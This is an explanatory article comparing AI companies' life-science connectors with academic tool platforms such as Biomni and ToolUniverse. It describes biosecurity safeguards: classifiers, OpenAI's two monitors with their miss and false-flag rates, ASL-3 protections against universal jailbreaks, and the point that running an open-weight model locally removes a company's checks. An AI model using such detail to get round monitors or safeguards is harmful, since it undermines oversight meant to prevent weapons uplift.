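# AI companies' connectors to life-science research software, and how they compare with academic platforms

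## How a connector works and why biological use is restricted

A connector lets an AI model search or act in another piece of software. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude for Life Sciences with connectors to programs that biologists already use. Other makers of general AI models have since released their own products. Together, these products connect to lab notebooks, literature databases, sequencing platforms and analysis software. University groups had built similar systems before Anthropic's launch. Stanford's Biomni and Harvard's ToolUniverse are useful comparisons because both connect language models to large collections of biomedical tools.

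The companies also restrict which biology questions their models will answer, because some of the knowledge that helps develop a vaccine would also help make a weapon. A scientist who installs a connector therefore needs to find out both what the model can access and which questions it will answer.

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a lab notebook or search a database by itself. As *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes, the model usually proposes a list of steps, the user carries them out one by one, and the model guesses whatever it cannot see. Tool calls let the model use other programs. A tool is an operation that a program offers, such as a literature search. To call it, the model writes the tool's name and the input values, and the application around the model runs the operation and returns the result to the model as text.

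Most connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such calls that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The AI application contains a client, and the outside service runs a server. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the client first requests a list of tools from the server. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool expects. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server, and the client passes the server's result to the model. The July 2026 edition of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) keeps the opening request for a list and lets clients store the reply for reuse.

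Nearly every product description also uses the terms "skill" and "plugin." A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that a model follows for one kind of task. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude for Life Sciences* gives the example of a skill for quality control of single-cell RNA data, which record gene activity cell by cell. Scientists can also write their own skills. A plugin is a package of skills and connectors that a user installs together.

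### One request, step by step

Benchling is an electronic lab notebook, software for recording a laboratory's experiments and results. More than 1,300 biotech companies use it, according to Benchling (2025). PubMed is the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature. Anthropic and Benchling advertise the same example of using the two together, in which a scientist asks Claude to compare the IC50 results from their last two Benchling experiments with recent PubMed articles on AAV stability.

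An IC50 is the concentration of a substance that cuts a biological activity by half, so a lower IC50 means a more potent substance. Gene therapies use adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus with its own genes removed, to carry a working gene into cells. The pairing is slightly odd because an IC50 measures potency, while the articles would mostly concern how stable virus particles are in storage or in the body. Claude would have to work out how the two are related or ask.

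According to Anthropic's *Using the Benchling connector in Claude*, the laboratory's Benchling account first needs three features switched on: Benchling's own AI search (Deep Research), access for outside programs, and the MCP server. An owner of the organisation's Claude account then adds the connector and pastes in a customer-specific server address. The scientist clicks "Connect" and signs in on Benchling's page. For PubMed, which holds only public data, Anthropic's instructions list no steps after clicking "Connect".

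Once both connections are active, Claude can choose from two lists of tools. The *Benchling* page in Anthropic's connector directory listed three in November 2026: `benchling_agent`, `benchling_task_status` and `benchling_agent_edit_entry`. The *PubMed* entry listed seven in December, including `search_articles`, `get_article_metadata` and `get_full_text_article`.

For the laboratory's own results, the obvious choice is `benchling_agent`. According to Benchling, the server uses Benchling's own AI agents to find the relevant data, which can include assay results, notebook text, attachments and inventory, and sends back an answer or a report. Claude does not search Benchling's tables itself, so if Benchling's agent picks the wrong pair of experiments as the "last two", Claude will compare the wrong numbers with the literature. The status tool presumably lets Claude check on a search that takes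 a while.

The PubMed side works more like a library catalogue. Claude sends search terms, gets back a list of articles, and then requests abstracts or full texts one at a time. According to Anthropic's October 2025 help page, PubMed has over 36 million citations, and PubMed Central, the free archive of complete articles, has about 8 million articles. For most papers, then, Claude can get an abstract at best, plus a link to the publisher. This limits what it can find for this request, because stability measurements tend to be in a paper's tables and figures and only sometimes in its abstract.

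Claude then writes the comparison from what the two servers returned. A careful scientist will want a link from each IC50 value to the experiment behind it. Anthropic describes the Benchling connector as giving summaries with links back to the source records. Benchling promised one-click traceability in its press release, but on its help page it promises links only in "some responses". Where the link is missing, the scientist has to look up the entry by hand before relying on the number.

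Benchling also states that data remain within the customer's own Benchling account at all times and that AI providers do not train models on them. The stored records do stay there, but Claude receives the answer that Benchling's agent writes, including any results it contains.

### Three places where access can stop

The same request can fail in the connected service, in the product account or in the model, and a different party controls each.

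Benchling runs each query from Claude as the signed-in user, with that user's permissions, and records it in the usual audit trail. A scientist who cannot open a colleague's project in Benchling cannot open it through Claude either. Anthropic notes one exception among its connectors, which is that a custom connector set up by an organisation with a shared credential gives every user the same access as that credential.

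An organisation's administrators decide what Claude may use. An owner has to add the connector before anyone can see it. On Enterprise plans, the owner can also limit it to certain groups and set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". A laboratory could let Claude query Benchling freely but block `benchling_agent_edit_entry`, which, judging by its name, changes notebook entries. If a member's role and the organisation-wide setting conflict, Anthropic applies the stricter one. None of these settings can give Claude more access than Benchling itself permits. In its training material for administrators, Anthropic suggests that most organisations start with read-only access and add write access once a group has shown that it needs it.

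An administrator's approval covers the tools as they were on the day of approval, but the outside developer controls the list of tools and can change it later. MCP includes a message for signalling that a server's tools have changed, and Anthropic warns in its directory that it cannot verify that tools will work as intended or stay the same.

The model is the last place where a request can be blocked. Even if Benchling grants the scientist full access and the administrator has switched everything on, a request can still be blocked there if the AI company judges its subject too dangerous. Neither the laboratory nor Benchling can lift that restriction.

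### Dual-use biology and the filters

Biologists call work dual-use when it can serve both beneficial research and the making of weapons. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI argued that the abilities that let a model reason over biological data or guide a lab experiment could help people with little expertise recreate a known threat, and could help skilled people too. It conceded that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. OpenAI made much the same case a year later in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026).

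The companies worry about uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could get elsewhere. Repeating a fact found in any textbook provides no uplift. Weeks of help troubleshooting a failed experiment might provide a lot, but honest graduate students want that same help.

The companies tell the cases apart with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and trigger a block when they detect restricted content. A classifier can mistakenly block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Setting a classifier to catch more dangerous requests generally means blocking more harmless ones.

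The AAV request shows why the line is hard to draw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) sorts biological content into three classes. The first, weaponisation, includes help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The second, "high risk dual use", covers meaningful help with designing, modifying, propagating or stabilising a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine or a therapy. The third, "low risk dual use", covers general explanations. A question about making a virus more stable seems to fall into the second class. An AAV vector does not replicate by itself, so the question should be allowed, but the classifier has to identify from the context that the question concerns a vector and distinguish AAV vectors from self-replicating agents.

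### The two designations of 2025

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to its abilities, requires ASL-3 for a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had been able to for the previous model.

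ASL-3 consists of a security standard and a deployment standard. The security standard requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from most thieves, since anyone who stole them could run the model without any filter. Anthropic listed more than 100 controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. The deployment standard requires the public product to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. This includes layered defences, testing by people who try to break them, quick repair of any gap, continued monitoring, and rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards.

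Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built the classifiers. Staff first classed uses as prohibited, possibly legitimate but related to weapons, or clearly permissible. They generated artificial requests and answers for each class and trained language models on them to block harmful exchanges and allow the rest. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. They were aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat the safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that building a weapon takes many exchanges over a long period, so a single leaked fact, such as sarin's chemical formula, matters much less than a jailbreak that works every time. The company called false positives inevitable and offered vetted organisations exemptions from some of the blocks.

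OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and use connectors to reach outside sources such as Google Drive. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" in biological risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold.

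The evidence OpenAI did publish was mixed. Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that would not refuse their requests. They saw substantial potential to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. In a separate test, people without a background in biosafety took timed quizzes about making two biological agents, once with search engines alone and once with ChatGPT agent as well. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one biological agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI ran this test on a pre-release version of the product to check its safeguards, and designed the test to detect only a large effect. The small changes in scores are therefore weak evidence about how much the model could help a novice without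 safeguards.

OpenAI responded to the "High" designation with several safeguards. It trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. It also added two monitors: a fast classifier flags anything related to biology and sends it to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user sees the answer. The monitors check the user's messages, the final answer and calls to outside tools, so they also cover requests made through a connector. OpenAI banned users who sought help with biological threats and reserved the right to report extreme cases to the police.

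OpenAI also published error rates for both monitors, which give some idea of what a biologist was up against:

| Monitor | Share of target content it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier (is this biology?) | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor (is this dangerous biology?) | 83.8% | 64.7% |

A wrong flag from the fast classifier does little harm, since it only sends the conversation on for a second look. The reasoning monitor's errors matter more. It missed about 16% of the exchanges it should have caught, and about 35% of those it flagged did not belong in the restricted classes. OpenAI tested it on deliberately hard material, borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so ordinary users would not have met these error rates. But many virologists and gene-therapy researchers work daily on the borderline between high-risk and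 low-risk dual use. OpenAI said it preferred to catch more dangerous exchanges even if that meant blocking some safe ones.

As written, OpenAI's rule was broader than Anthropic's. Anthropic aimed its new classifiers at a narrow class of weapons-related information. By default, OpenAI gave the general public high-level answers but withheld step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting across dual-use work, such as virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering. OpenAI was still treating new models as "High" in August 2026, when it updated GPT-5.6. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked biology requests in June 2026, but the company had partly lifted the block by September.

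OpenAI acknowledged in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* notice that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The programme let the company's models give vetted institutions more detail on dual-use questions while still blocking help with weapons. Only select institutions with a service agreement could apply, which excluded biologists who had only an ordinary subscription.

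## Academic tool platforms before the companies' connectors, to autumn 2025

When Anthropic launched its first connectors in October 2025, biologists could already give a language model hundreds of scientific tools, mostly for free. FutureHouse, a research non-profit in San Francisco, had opened a website in May with four research agents, language models that plan and carry out a series of steps with tools. A Stanford team described its agent, Biomni, in June, and a Harvard team released ToolUniverse in September.

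Biomni is a complete agent with its own software environment. ToolUniverse is a set of tools that scientists attach to a model of their choice. FutureHouse runs its agents on its own servers and takes questions through a web page or from other programs.

### Biomni

In *Biomni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first identified the tools biologists use. They had a language model extract the tasks, software and databases from 100 recent papers in each of the 25 subject areas of bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints. That makes 2,500 papers, although their abstract claims tens of thousands of publications. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

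The team kept the fields closest to drug discovery and clinical medicine, which left about 1,900 recurring tasks. It then dropped duplicates and any task a model could do with a few lines of code. Scientists and coding agents wrote tools for the hardest of the remaining tasks, and each tool had to pass a test. The final collection had 150 tools, including laboratory protocols and specialised AI models, alongside 105 software packages and 59 databases.

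Reading about all of these before every question would overload the model, so a separate language model first looks at the user's question and picks the functions, datasets and packages likely to help. The main model writes a numbered plan, then writes code for the next step in Python, R or Bash. The environment runs the code and returns the output, and the model revises its plan and continues until it has an answer.

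Writing code gives the model more freedom than the single tool calls described earlier. For instance, it could write a loop that looks up a thousand genes and prints only the ten that matter, so it doesn't have to read the other results. To test whether this helped, Huang and colleagues built a version of Biomni that chained single actions instead of planning in code. The full version scored 20.4% higher on average across eight research tasks.

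Biomni's developers published its code under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use, but some of the tools and databases it includes have stricter terms. Biomni runs on the scientist's own computer and downloads about 11 GB of data the first time it runs. The scientist also supplies an access key for a language model and pays its provider. The settings file marks an Anthropic key as required and keys for OpenAI, Google and other providers as optional, and the developers' sample code calls Claude Sonnet 4.

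The developers warn that Biomni runs model-written code with full system privileges, so a mistake in that code could reach any file or password on the machine. They recommend an isolated environment for serious use. Biomni also has a web version, which had a waiting list at launch. Scripps AI Enablement, a catalogue of AI tools for research, lists it as free. The two versions differ because the developers froze the downloadable one on 15 April 2025.

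### How Biomni did in its first tests

Huang and colleagues tested Biomni on 315 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research questions. Biomni scored 74.4% on questions that require database lookups, compared with 74.7% for human experts and 40.8% for a coding agent without Biomni's environment. It scored 81.9% on questions about DNA and protein sequences, compared with 78.8% for the experts. The team had tuned Biomni's database tools on 45 other LAB-Bench questions, so the test questions were of a familiar kind.

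The team did no such tuning for 52 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Biomni scored 17.3%, or about nine right answers, and the underlying model alone scored 6.0%, or about three.

The eight research tasks were closer to daily work and included diagnosing a rare disease and labelling cell types. Biomni beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet without tools by an average of 402.3%. That average is not very informative, because relative gains become very large when the baseline is close to zero, and one gain in the team's chart is infinite. Biomni's 43.0% average lead over a coding agent is more informative.

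The team tested Biomni's laboratory planning on cloning, in which a biologist inserts a piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. A reviewer scored each plan for accuracy and completeness without knowing its source. Biomni matched a postdoctoral researcher with more than five years of cloning experience and did better than a trainee with a master's degree. It is unclear how many tasks the test covered, since the number is 10 in the results section and 20 in the methods section. A scientist then followed one of Biomni's protocols exactly and sequenced two of the resulting bacterial colonies. Both were correct, which is encouraging, but this was only one success with a routine procedure.

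Another case study shows why someone has to check Biomni's output. A researcher gave Biomni 458 files from wearable sensors and asked it to find patterns in body temperature after meals. It found an average rise of 2.19 °C and individual rises as high as 15.56 °C, and Huang and colleagues presented the spread as a sign of different metabolic types. A meal can't raise a person's body temperature by 15 °C. The sensors measured skin temperature, and a loose sensor or a warm room seems a more likely cause.

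Other systems have since scored higher. In February 2026, *S1-NexusAgent* (2026) reported 76.07% on Biomni's own benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 66.9% for the best Biomni agent in the comparison.

### ToolUniverse

ToolUniverse began as part of TxAgent, a Harvard agent for questions about drug treatment. An early version of its code page, mims-harvard's *ToolUniverse*, listed 211 biomedical tools. *Democratizing AI scientists using ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 600 tools by September 2025.

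The model receives two operations, Find Tool and Call Tool, rather than 600 tool descriptions. With Find Tool, the model describes what it needs and gets back the specifications of matching tools, which resemble the entries in an MCP server's list. The search can match keywords, have another language model choose, or compare numerical representations of the request and of each tool's description. Keyword search is quick and needs no AI model. The language model handles vague or many-sided requests better, but it can consider only as many tools as fit in its input.

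Call Tool runs the chosen tool after ToolUniverse checks the model's inputs against the specification. If something fails, the model gets an error message and can try again.

Users can also add tools by registering their own code, connecting an MCP server, or describing a tool in plain language for a group of AI agents to write. The agents test and score their own work, and aim for at least 9 out of 10 before they release a tool.

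ToolUniverse is free and open source, installs with one command, and can run on the user's computer or over a network through MCP. Large machine-learning models stay on remote servers because they need special hardware. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *ToolUniverse* entry, most of the tools only read from public services, some require the user's own access keys, and Anthropic offered ToolUniverse as a connector in early 2026. Gao and colleagues name Claude, GPT and Gemini as suitable models, along with open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

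Their evidence that it works is one case study on high cholesterol, which they ran with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompting it separately for each stage. The model found eleven proteins that a drug might target and consulted a human expert, and HMG-CoA reductase, the target of statins, was chosen. The model then picked lovastatin as the drug to improve, retrieved similar molecules and used two prediction models to estimate how well each would bind and whether it would enter the brain, where statins can cause side effects. The researchers selected one molecule, and a patent search showed that others had already patented it for heart disease.

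Gao and colleagues read this as a sign that the system can recover real discoveries, but the numbers are less persuasive. The candidate appears in their results under two identifiers, with predicted binding probabilities of 0.44 and 0.41. "Mevinolin", an older name for lovastatin, scored 0.39, and repeated runs of the same prediction varied by more than the gap between it and the candidate. Pravastatin, an approved drug that the team counts as a second success, ranked near the bottom for binding and stood out only for its lower chance of entering the brain. Nobody tested any of the molecules in a laboratory. The team also did not measure how often Find Tool returns the right tool, which is probably what a prospective user would most want to know.

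### FutureHouse's agents

*FutureHouse Platform* (Skarlinski, Nadolski and colleagues, 2025) announced four agents on 1 May 2025. Crow answers questions from the scientific literature, Falcon writes longer reviews, Owl checks whether anyone has done a given experiment before, and Phoenix helps plan chemistry experiments. All four were free to try and required no installation. Claude did the reasoning, according to Anthropic's *FutureHouse powers scientific discovery agents with Claude*, which also mentions plans for usage limits.

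Crow is the new name for PaperQA, as MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* explains. An earlier version had been tested more carefully than Biomni or ToolUniverse. For that test, described in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) wrote 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science answered some of the same questions. They had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on how well they did.

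| | PaperQA2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of the questions answered | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| Correct, of all questions | 66.0% | 67.7% |

The title's claim of "superhuman" performance is based on the first row. PaperQA2 declined to answer about 22% of the questions, so it was wrong less often than the experts but did not get more questions right. Being wrong less often is still useful in a literature search, because a wrong answer can waste more of a scientist's time than no answer. The test predates the public platform, and the team ran it with several companies' models, so the scores may not apply to Crow.

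PaperQA2 did all this with four tools, which search for papers, follow citations, gather evidence and write the answer.

### What a tool count includes

Open Targets, a public database that links genes and proteins to diseases, was available on all three platforms. In Biomni, it is one of the 59 databases and has a single function, in which a language model turns a plain-language question into a database query. ToolUniverse has at least three Open Targets tools. The cholesterol study used one to look up a disease, another to list the proteins associated with it and a third to check whether a drug could act on a protein. FutureHouse said that Falcon could use Open Targets but published no count.

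Neither splitting a database into narrow operations nor offering it as a single function is clearly better. Narrow operations are predictable, but the model has to find the right one. A single function is easier to find, but the model inside it may write the wrong query. The companies' counts need the same care, because Anthropic's PubMed connector is one connector with seven tools.

Gao and colleagues' own breakdown shows how varied the "more than 600 tools" were. It adds up to 595:

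| Type of tool in ToolUniverse, September 2025 | Number | Example of what one does |
|---|---|---|
| Links to outside data services | 281 | Searches PubChem for a chemical structure |
| Scientific software packages | 164 | Returns information about a package |
| Databases | 84 | Looks up a drug's pathways in DrugBank |
| AI agents | 38 | Proposes hypotheses |
| Machine-learning models | 17 | Predicts how tightly a molecule binds |
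| Human expert feedback | 6 | Sends a question to a person |
| Embedding stores | 4 | Searches stored text by meaning |
| Robotics | 1 | Sends a message to a robot |

ToolUniverse's 164 software entries return installation instructions, examples and links to documentation but do not run the software, so more than a quarter of its total is reference material. Biomni's 105 packages are already installed, and the model can use them straight away. ToolUniverse also has several entries for consulting one human expert, since sending the question and fetching the reply are separate tools.

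Tool counts can vary even for a single project. Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* gave 82 tools, 108 packages and 68 databases, based on Biomni's website. A platform may also use few of its tools on any one job. In the eight research tasks, Biomni typically used between zero and four of its 150 specialised tools.

### Biological misuse

None of the three groups published a policy on biological weapons with its platform. Huang and colleagues chose Biomni's tools for difficulty and usefulness, and their main text does not mention excluding any as dangerous. They included microbiology, immunology and synthetic biology, all of which involve some dual-use work. They warn instead about patients' health data on the website and code with too much access to the user's computer.

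Gao and colleagues include "safety checklists" and "compliance controls" in a list of ToolUniverse's features, but describe none that deals with biological misuse. Their reviewers checked whether tools gave correct results. FutureHouse did slightly more, since Phoenix had tools to check whether a proposed molecule was toxic, though this applies to chemistry. FutureHouse's *Terms & Conditions* (2023), written for its website before the platform existed, prohibit unlawful content, malicious code and fraud, but do not mention biology.

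In practice, most of the protection came from the company whose model the platform called, and it varied by model. Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4, while Biomni's sample code called the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Users of Biomni or ToolUniverse could also switch to an open-weight model on their own machine, which removed the company's checks. FutureHouse chose and ran the model itself, so its users could not switch.

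How much this mattered depended on the tool. Looking up a protein in a public database provides almost no uplift. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) is more concerned with specialised tools that used to require training, because an agent can now choose one, prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs. The Forum is an industry body whose members sell restricted models, so it has some interest in this claim being accepted. But Biomni outperformed the trainee in the cloning test, which supports the claim, at least for an ordinary and harmless procedure.

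## Anthropic's first connectors, October 2025 to early 2026

Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences on 20 October 2025, giving subscribers the existing Claude Sonnet 4.5 model with six connectors to scientific services and a skill for checking single-cell data. It also promised a library of prompts and help from its specialists. Anthropic said scientists had until then mostly used Claude for single tasks, such as writing statistical code or summarising papers. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of biology and life sciences, wanted a meaningful share of the world's life-science work to run on Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025).

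### The six connectors

Four of the connectors were remote, meaning Claude contacts a server on the internet. Benchling and 10x Genomics came as desktop extensions, which run on the scientist's own computer. The account requirements below come from Anthropic's *Life Sciences Marketplace for Claude Code*, a page for users of its programming tool.

| Connector | What Claude could do with it | Account | Type at launch |
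|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Search and read articles | None | Remote |
| Scholar Gateway (Wiley) | Search and read passages from articles | User's Scholar Gateway account | Remote |
| BioRender | Search icons and figure templates | User's BioRender account | Remote |
| Synapse.org | Search datasets and read their descriptions | User's Synapse account | Remote |
| Benchling | Search and summarise lab records (writing unclear) | User's Benchling account | Desktop extension |
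| 10x Genomics | Upload data, run analyses, download results | User's 10x Cloud account | Desktop extension |

Anthropic runs the PubMed connector itself, according to *PubMed Connector Risk*, a listing by the security vendor PromptArmor. The connector can search PubMed and match a citation to its record, so a scientist can have Claude check that a reference exists. Many PubMed entries have only an abstract, a gap that the Scholar Gateway connector partly fills. It supplies relevant snippets from a collection of over 3 million peer-reviewed articles, according to Anthropic's *Using the Scholar Gateway Connector in Claude*. However, a snippet can leave out a caveat that comes two paragraphs later. Researchers whose institutions did not subscribe had only a free trial of Scholar Gateway, due to end on 31 January 2026.

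BioRender is a service for drawing scientific figures. An early BioRender help page describes only searching its icons and templates. Anthropic's later directory entry, *BioRender*, lists tools that also generate first drafts of new figures.

Synapse is a platform for sharing research data. Anthropic announced its connector as a way for scientists to share and analyse data together, but that description fits Synapse itself better than the connector. The tools described in Sage Bionetworks' *Using the Synapse MCP Server* search for datasets, list folder contents, and show a file's description and history. To get the data itself, Sage Bionetworks suggests having Claude find the dataset's identifier and write Python code to download it.

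It is unclear whether the Benchling connector could change records at launch. SiliconANGLE described a demonstration in which a scientist compared two dosing plans, and Claude took the data from Benchling, built tables and then updated the original system. But Benchling mentioned only searches, summaries and reports in its launch statement, and Anthropic's help page from the period doesn't mention changing records either. A tool for editing notebook entries was listed in Anthropic's directory by November 2026.

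The 10x Genomics connector did more than the others. The company sells kits and instruments for measuring gene activity in single cells, and its cloud service processes the data. A scientist tells Claude where the raw sequencing files are, which kit produced them and which analysis to run. Claude creates a project, uploads the files, starts the analysis, checks its progress and downloads the results. In R&D World, 10x's chief technology officer, Michael Schnall-Levin, called this a first step, giving Claude access to the company's existing cloud tools. The calculations are therefore the same as before, but there is a new risk that Claude will choose the wrong settings.

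10x Genomics tells users to log in to their cloud account and verify everything Claude has done there. Claude could not cancel or delete an analysis, so it could not destroy earlier results, but a scientist who noticed a mistake had to stop the run in the web application. The service runs up to 25 analyses at once, so a mistake could affect many of them. One of the company's sample prompts instructs Claude to work out the right analysis for a folder of samples from their names and to ask for confirmation before starting.

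### The quality-control skill

Some of the "cells" in raw single-cell RNA data are damaged cells or droplets that contained no cell, and they distort later analysis unless they are removed.

The skill that Anthropic released with the connectors, single-cell-rna-qc, helps remove them. Anthropic's *How to use the single-cell-rna-qc skill with Claude* recommends it to researchers who want to check their data without writing code from scratch. According to the instructions in Anthropic's *single-cell-rna-qc*, the skill includes a finished Python script, so in a standard case Claude only has to choose the settings and run it. The script accepts output files from 10x's software or files in the common AnnData format, and works in four steps:

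1. It measures each cell's total RNA count, the number of genes detected, and the shares of RNA from mitochondrial, ribosomal and haemoglobin genes. A high mitochondrial share often means that the cell broke open and lost much of its other RNA.
2. It flags cells with unusual values. For each measure, the script finds the median across all cells and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the cells' distances from that first median. A cell with value *x* is an outlier if |*x* − median| > *k* × MAD, where the user can change *k*. If the median mitochondrial share were 4%, the MAD 1% and *k* 5, the script would flag cells above 9%.
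3. It removes genes that appear in only a few cells.
4. It plots the data before and after filtering, with the thresholds marked.

The script saves the filtered data in one file and the original data with the new measurements in another, so a scientist can later filter the data differently.

The MAD method adapts to each dataset, which matters because healthy heart muscle cells and neurons have more mitochondrial RNA than most other cells. Anthropic set the default thresholds loosely to avoid losing rare cell types, and tells users to always inspect the plots. The names of mitochondrial genes start with "MT-" in humans and "mt-" in mice, so with the wrong setting the script could miss those genes and fail to remove damaged cells. The skill leaves some problems, such as droplets that contain two cells, to other software.

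*Claude for Life Science Teams*, a later Anthropic sales page, includes a sample prompt for using the skill with fixed limits of 200 to 6,000 genes per cell and at most 15% mitochondrial content. The skill's instructions, however, describe MAD thresholds as better than fixed cut-offs.

### The Protocol QA score

Anthropic's main evidence that Claude had improved at laboratory work was Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Protocol QA, a test of how well a model understands laboratory protocols. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for Sonnet 4 and a human baseline of 0.79. If these figures are shares of correct answers, Sonnet 4.5 made about a third fewer errors than Sonnet 4. Anthropic reported a similar improvement on BixBench, a test of bioinformatics tasks, but gave no figures in the text of the announcement.

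McKay noted in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration* that Anthropic did not detail the test's methodology. The four-point lead over humans is small and hard to interpret without knowing how many questions there were and who answered them. The nine-point gain over Sonnet 4 is better evidence of progress.

Neither comparison measures how well Claude uses connectors. Understanding a protocol helps Claude draft one from Benchling records, but Claude must also find the right experiment, call the right tool with the right inputs and notice when a result is missing. A useful test would give Claude the same research tasks with and without the connectors, as Biomni's developers did when they compared their agent with a coding agent that lacked its tools. Anthropic's launch announcement included no such comparison. In January 2026 Anthropic gave results for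 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on medical calculations and on a Stanford test of medical tasks for agents. The Stanford test is closer to connector work, but it covers medicine rather than life-science research.

Anthropic said the Benchling dosing comparison in its first demonstration took minutes instead of days. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* that, in a second demonstration, Claude helped draft a protocol for a mid-stage trial of a hypothetical Parkinson's drug in about an hour instead of many days. Anthropic chose both examples, and the press accounts don't include the number of errors a specialist had to correct.

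### The January 2026 additions

The Parkinson's demonstration was part of an expansion that Anthropic announced on 11 January 2026. The company had concentrated on preclinical research in October and now extended the product to clinical trials and regulatory work. Anthropic added seven life-science connectors:

- Medidata, for past enrolment figures and the performance of trial sites (only for customers of one Medidata product)
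- ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials
- ToolUniverse, Harvard's collection of scientific tools
- bioRxiv and medRxiv, the preprint servers for biology and medicine, in one connector
- Open Targets, for finding and ranking possible drug targets
- ChEMBL, a database of drugs and other biologically active compounds
- Owkin, whose agent detects cells and maps tumours in tissue images

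Anthropic also released skills for choosing a research problem, converting instrument data to a standard format, running two kinds of bioinformatics software and drafting trial protocols. Benchling became available in Claude's web version, where users sign in through their organisation's account. Claude for Healthcare, a separate product for hospitals and insurers, added connectors to Medicare coverage rules, diagnosis codes and a registry of healthcare providers.

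Several of the additions were resources that the academic platforms already used. The Open Targets connector is remote and read-only, and its data is in the public domain, according to Anthropic's *Using the Open Targets Connector in Claude*. The preprint connector runs on a server owned by deepsense.ai, one of the consulting firms Anthropic works with. It covers more than 260,000 preprints, according to its documentation, *bioRxiv Connector*, which warns users not to report preprints as established information.

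ToolUniverse, which came as a desktop extension, brought by far the most tools. Anthropic's *Using the ToolUniverse Extension in Claude* gives the number as "600+". Many of them overlap with the other connectors, because ToolUniverse has its own links to PubMed, ChEMBL, Open Targets and ClinicalTrials.gov. Adding its total to theirs would count the same databases twice. Anthropic's connector directory lists ToolUniverse as added in April 2026, three months after the announcement.

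Biomni's connector came after the January additions. Phylo, the company behind the commercial version, Biomni Lab, announced a connector for Claude and OpenAI's Codex on 25 June in *Announcing Biomni Everywhere* (2026). PromptArmor's *Biomni Lab Connector Risk* lists ten tools for it, including ones for uploading a file, starting a task and waiting for the next update. Claude can use the connector to hand a whole task to another agent on Phylo's servers and collect the results, whereas with ToolUniverse it picks each scientific tool and sees each result. Handing over the task leaves Claude with fewer steps, but a scientist who wants to know how Biomni reached an answer has to check the code and references that come back.

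Anthropic's announcement came days after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where users could ask about their own health and connect their medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal. A University of Virginia newsletter post, *OpenAI and Anthropic launch life sciences research and healthcare connectors* (2026), concluded that OpenAI had added little for researchers and that Claude now had the better tools for them.

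That was a fair description of what scientists got that week, but the two companies' customers partly overlapped. Anthropic also let US subscribers connect their health records and laboratory results to Claude. *Anthropic's Claude heads deeper into healthcare with HIPAA-ready tools* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also announced a product for healthcare organisations.

### What inherited permissions leave open

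Claude normally inherits the user's permissions, so it can open any record the user can, but no others. For the head of a laboratory, that may be every experiment the group has recorded. According to Anthropic's current guide, Claude can use a connected app when the app seems relevant to the conversation, even if the user hasn't named it.

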